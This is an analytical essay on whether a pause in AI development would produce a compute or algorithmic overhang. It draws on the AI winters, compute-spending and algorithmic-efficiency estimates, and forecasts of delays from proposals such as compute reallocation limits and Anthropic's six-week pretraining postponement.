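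He draws on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them. He doubts that a field could replace its concepts three times in five years, however many brilliant people joined at the end. This is Shulman and Sandberg's serial bottleneck applied to safety research. If the bottleneck slows AI progress after a pause, as they thought, it should also limit what many safety researchers joining late could do.

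One reader of *A note about differential technological development* replied that little of the alignment research under way seemed to need long sequences of steps. To this reader, much of the theoretical work looked confused, and without real systems to check it against, progress was hard to tell from a persuasive mistake. Another reader cared most about how long the world has between understanding the basic shape of advanced AI and facing a strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future's value. Going from five years to twenty would then be worth 1 to 2 percent, minus any loss from AI arriving earlier.

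Soares's model also does not specify when the 25 years can begin. If theorists can start before seeing the relevant kind of AI, having GPT-3 in 2010 would have left them less time. If they need to see such a system first, they could have started ten years sooner, while by Christiano's estimate the deadline would have come only five years sooner, so they would have gained five years of sequential work.

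The discussion of Sotala's post compared AI to steam and combustion engines. One commenter said that researchers learn little by noticing that a new engine runs surprisingly well, and need to open it up and put sensors inside. Sotala's side answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist. A third person thought nineteenth-century engineers had mainly needed a general theory, which turned out to be thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of that theory in 1824, more than a century after the first working steam engines, which supports the case for an early start. But a badly understood steam engine could only destroy itself and whatever stood nearby, so the damage was limited while engineers waited for the theory.

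## What the winters imply for a pause in AI development today

The slump in neural networks ended when researchers chose to return to them. Under a government pause they couldn't make that choice, so a burst of progress would have to wait until the restriction ended or somebody evaded it. In *Cruxes for overhang*, on the AI Impacts blog, Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been without it.

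A limit on training runs can end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a rival country seems to be pulling ahead. It can also end gradually, with the ceiling rising in steps so that nobody can use the whole stock of compute at once. Stein-Perlman advises anyone who designs a ceiling to think about what comes after it.

The second condition is harder to judge because each advance in AI helps produce the next. Better systems bring in revenue, investors, staff and usage data, and they speed up research on their successors. A paused developer loses some of these benefits, so Stein-Perlman thinks fully catching up is even less realistic than it first appears. How much it loses depends on the rules of the pause. A company that must stop training but can still sell its existing models keeps its revenue and users.

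In the AI winters, catching up was quickest where other people had kept working on the methods, so which work continues during a pause may matter more than how long the pause lasts.

### A jump or another winter

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, partly by building up an overhang. Altman had raised the same worry about stored compute if AI arrived late, and Belrose's argument extends it to a ban. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a forum post by wolajacy from November 2026, opposed a pause for nearly the opposite reason. On this view, only Moore's law and growing investment push AI forward, and investment depends on momentum. Progress is hard to restart once investors lose confidence, so a pause would probably amount to an AI winter, with only Moore's law still driving progress.

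The objections that a pause would cause a lasting winter and that it would end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities weaken each other. If investors stay away when the pause ends, few developers can afford to use the accumulated hardware, and the jump is small. If investors come back at once, the pause has not caused a lasting winter. An opponent of a pause can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but should not count the full harm of both.

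In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that a stopped AI industry would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace's main argument for stopping is that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure nobody stops AI too much. Grace compares the opposing view to someone who is on fire and doesn't want anyone to put it out, in case they can never get warm again. Grace also argues that the usual harm from a badly designed rule is some unintended slowing, which Grace would not regret.

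If Grace is right that work would resume, Stein-Perlman's first condition becomes more important, because the restriction will end, possibly suddenly. The stakes alone don't settle whether a particular pause is a good idea. If a pause ended in a large enough jump, it could leave less time to prepare at the dangerous stage, and Grace's argument would then count against it.

Some defenders of the overhang argument apply it only to a case where governments wait to act until AI has put huge numbers of people out of work and is close to automating AI research. The governments then limit compute but let research on methods continue, and a small gain in efficiency soon makes it possible to build a dangerous system within the limit. This could happen, but it is a weak argument against pausing, because the same system would presumably arrive sooner without the limit. The pause does harm only if it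 lasts long enough for a large stock of chips to build up but ends before safety researchers have made much use of the time.

### AI now pays for much of its own hardware

During the winters, computers improved whether or not anyone in AI bought them, but AI companies are now very large buyers. From July to September 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

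Anthropic's yearly spending therefore rose about ninetyfold in roughly three years. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years, it improved less than threefold over the same period. Almost all of the growth in Anthropic's computing power came from higher spending, and a pause would put much of that spending at risk.

Demand from AI companies also affects how fast hardware improves. Chipmakers spend heavily on each new generation because they expect to sell it, and AI companies are now among the customers they design for. Some critics of the overhang argument add that data center construction has led to attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants. A long pause would remove much of the reason for these investments, so Heninger's point about lost customers is stronger today than it was in 1970 or 1990.

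This effect would take time. Companies have already ordered chips and begun to build data centers, and they would finish many of these during a pause of a year or two. If some buyers cancelled their orders, others might get chips more cheaply. Hardware could therefore accumulate almost as fast during a short pause as it does during ordinary development, while a pause of ten years would slow chipmaking itself.

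### How much of the recent progress came from methods

A stock of chips is dangerous if hardware drives AI progress, but if methods drive it, the main question is whether people can go on improving them during a pause. Recent estimates give methods the larger share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

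Part of this progress happens after the largest training run is over. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, it practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A ban on larger pretraining runs would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies under such a limit would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and spend the time looking for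 better training methods.

Finding those methods takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress $v$ depends on research labor $L$ (by people or AI) and research compute $C$:

$$v \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If a company's research compute would have quadrupled in a year but a restriction keeps it fixed, software progress at the end of that year runs at $4^{-0.45}$, or 54 percent, of the speed it would have had. The exponents are rough, but they support the view that a compute limit slows algorithmic progress a good deal without stopping it.

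Compute also affects how much a new method helps. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied gains that appear only at large scale, which Epoch AI had also discussed. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests how little progress is visible on small runs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on various combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

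If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. At sixfold a year, it would be about 47,000-fold. The two estimates measure different things, since Patel and Han used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning, and trained at a scale ten million times smaller than a run of $10^{26}$ operations. But if much of the gap comes from scale, a limit on the size of training runs also lowers the apparent rate of algorithmic progress, and some of the missing gain appears later, when the limit is raised.

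*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company's largest run takes $10^{25}$ operations in 2025. Its largest run in 2026 uses new methods and takes $3 \times 10^{25}$. The old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match the 2026 model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. On a run of the 2025 size, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, in which case the first figure overstates the gain. Davidson thinks this bias is small in companies' own estimates, because they probably measure progress every few months and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

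A long-lasting ceiling on training runs would make the effect larger. In Davidson's example, a company that found the new methods under a ceiling of $10^{25}$ would see a 2.5-fold gain. When the ceiling rose to $3 \times 10^{25}$, the company would get three times the compute, and the gain from the methods would rise to 3.3-fold. Together these would be worth about four times as much as before, compared with three times from the added compute alone. However, researchers might overlook a method that does nothing useful below the ceiling, and would then have to discover it after the pause.

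Because AI is now progressing faster, developers would have more to make up after a pause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample from the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. To catch up fully after missing one year at the new rate, developers would have to make as much progress as they made in seven years at the old rate, and the winters include no example of catching up by that much.

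### Stopping training, stopping research or stopping both

A rough calculation shows how much the form of a pause matters. Assume the pause lasts two years, methods normally become six times as efficient each year, chip price-performance doubles in two years, and the budget for the largest training run stays the same. The "effective compute" of the first run after the pause, relative to the last run before it, is the gain from methods multiplied by the gain from chips.

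| What the pause stops | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Effective compute at restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 36 | 2 | 72 |
| Research, while chips improve | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and chip progress | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If only large training runs stop, developers still reach 72 by the end, as they would have without a pause, but all the missing progress arrives in one step. This jump is an upper limit, because researchers without growing compute would find fewer methods and developers would have had no practice with larger runs. If progress on methods (in doublings) ran at half speed, the gain from methods would be 6 and the total 12. Even a twelvefold jump is substantial, and most of it comes from stored ideas. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an "algorithmic overhang". Annawang wants companies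 to test each new model for a fixed period before using it internally, but decided against also blocking the training of the next version, partly because of this overhang.

A ceiling on compute might even improve research on efficiency. One reader suggested to Stein-Perlman that laboratories focus on using the next, larger computer and neglect efficiency gains that are harder to find. With a fixed amount of compute, they might find methods that also work better at large scale. Stein-Perlman doubts that staff can easily switch from scaling up to inventing algorithms, and would be surprised if laboratories weren't already looking for such methods. I know of no winter that tests this, because researchers in the 1970s had small machines and no large ones to return to.

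In the second row, software stalls while hardware improves, which is the situation Shulman and Sandberg feared. It is the milder case because methods are now advancing so fast. Effective compute normally doubles about every four months, growing about 8.5-fold a year, and hardware accounts for only 16 percent of those doublings. Hardware gains during a two-year pause would therefore make up about four months of the lost time, and the pause would delay AI by some twenty months.

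The result changes if companies keep buying more chips while research stops. Suppose spending on compute grows fourfold a year with or without the pause. In two years the companies would have 32 times as much compute, and after the pause they would make up about half of the lost time. They would probably have little reason to buy on that scale with no new models to train, unless customers wanted to use the existing ones far more. The size of the overhang therefore depends heavily on what AI companies are still allowed to sell during the pause.

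If a pause stops both research and chip progress, developers restart where they left off, as in the second of Stein-Perlman's two models, or somewhat behind if experienced staff have left. No new training overhang builds up, but the chips that existed before the pause remain, and anyone who then built a much better system could use them to run many copies of it. A pause of any kind leaves that run-time overhang in place unless governments also take chips out of use.

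Real proposals fall between the cases in the table. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company devotes 64 percent to such research and 19 percent to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting research compute from 64 to 15 percent roughly halves the speed of software progress if labor stays the same.

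Under this proposal the chips would earn money from customers, so the company would have good reason to buy more. When the limit ended, the company could move them back to research and have about four times the research compute almost at once. A partial pause like this is easier for companies to bear than a complete stop, but it preserves more of an overhang. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable agreement.

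### How long a compute limit holds

Better methods also make a compute limit easier to evade. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a system that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and about $5 \times 10^{23}$ after three, not much more than GPT-3 needed. The decline would be slower if many of the gains work only at large scale or if the limit slows research, but a fixed limit would still become less effective over time.

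*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) expresses alarm at Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, because many proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic progress public, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster able to use it. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more.

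Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, drew a similar conclusion about regulation. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish thinks a legal threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ since June. If methods improve sixfold a year, they would offset this tenfold reduction in the threshold in about fifteen months. McCandlish therefore also wants rules that take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

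A pause in one country leaves the others free to continue, and Stein-Perlman warns that very strict American rules might drive companies abroad or make them irrelevant. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a pause by American companies to slow Chinese ones as well, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is reasonable while Chinese companies are behind, but the effect would weaken as they caught up. They could eventually supply the methods that American companies used when they resumed development, much as speech research supplied methods for translation.

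### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Other research continued, so this is a small example of the first kind of pause in the table.

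Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the model's estimate, developers recover about 94 percent of the 42 days, which is almost complete catch-up on the scale between Stein-Perlman's two models.

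The estimate comes from a model of takeoff in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so each helps develop the next. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest version of the model to assess a related proposal, which would make companies wait before using a new model in their own research. They explain that waiting slows progress only slightly because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

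A simpler calculation gives a feel for the number. Suppose research now runs at speed 1, and the next model would raise it to $1 + g$. If that model arrives $D$ days late, the company misses $Dg$ days' worth of research at the old speed, and needs

$$\frac{Dg}{1+g}$$

days to make it up at the new one. With $D = 42$, a delay of two and a half days means that $g$ is about 6 percent. The six weeks would matter far more if the next model were going to double the speed of research, since the delay would then be 21 days. (The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed than this, and its figures are medians of wide distributions.)

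The calculation assumes that the late start does not also delay every later model, and that the January run can use everything researchers have learned in the meantime. Methods that improve sixfold a year improve by about 23 percent in six weeks, so the postponed run should produce a somewhat better model than the November one would have. Both assumptions are reasonable for six weeks. They become less reasonable as a pause gets longer, because developers miss whole generations of models and the experience of training them.

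The group's estimates for other measures show how much depends on what stops.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before use in AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same with 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
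| At most 15 percent of compute for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every model. Each model starts helping with research later, so its successor also arrives later, and the delays accumulate. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, more than twice the length of the wait in both cases. They conclude that these delays fall short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing.

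All the figures in the table come from one group and rest on its assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, so their agreement is not independent evidence. An estimate of two or three days can't be checked against the winters, since the shortest pause among them lasted years. The winters do support the estimate's direction, because the fields that caught up fastest had methods that someone had kept developing.

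Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate if he meant that the next model would arrive six weeks later. What Anthropic can do a year after that may hardly change, because the company can make up the lost time. The delay would then do little harm to Anthropic, but it would also do little to slow AI.

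One commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that, besides delaying the training run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If that reduced its research labor by a tenth, software progress would be about 6 percent slower by Greenblatt's formula. Over six weeks, this would set progress back two to three days, as much as postponing the training run, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the researchers stay in their new jobs.
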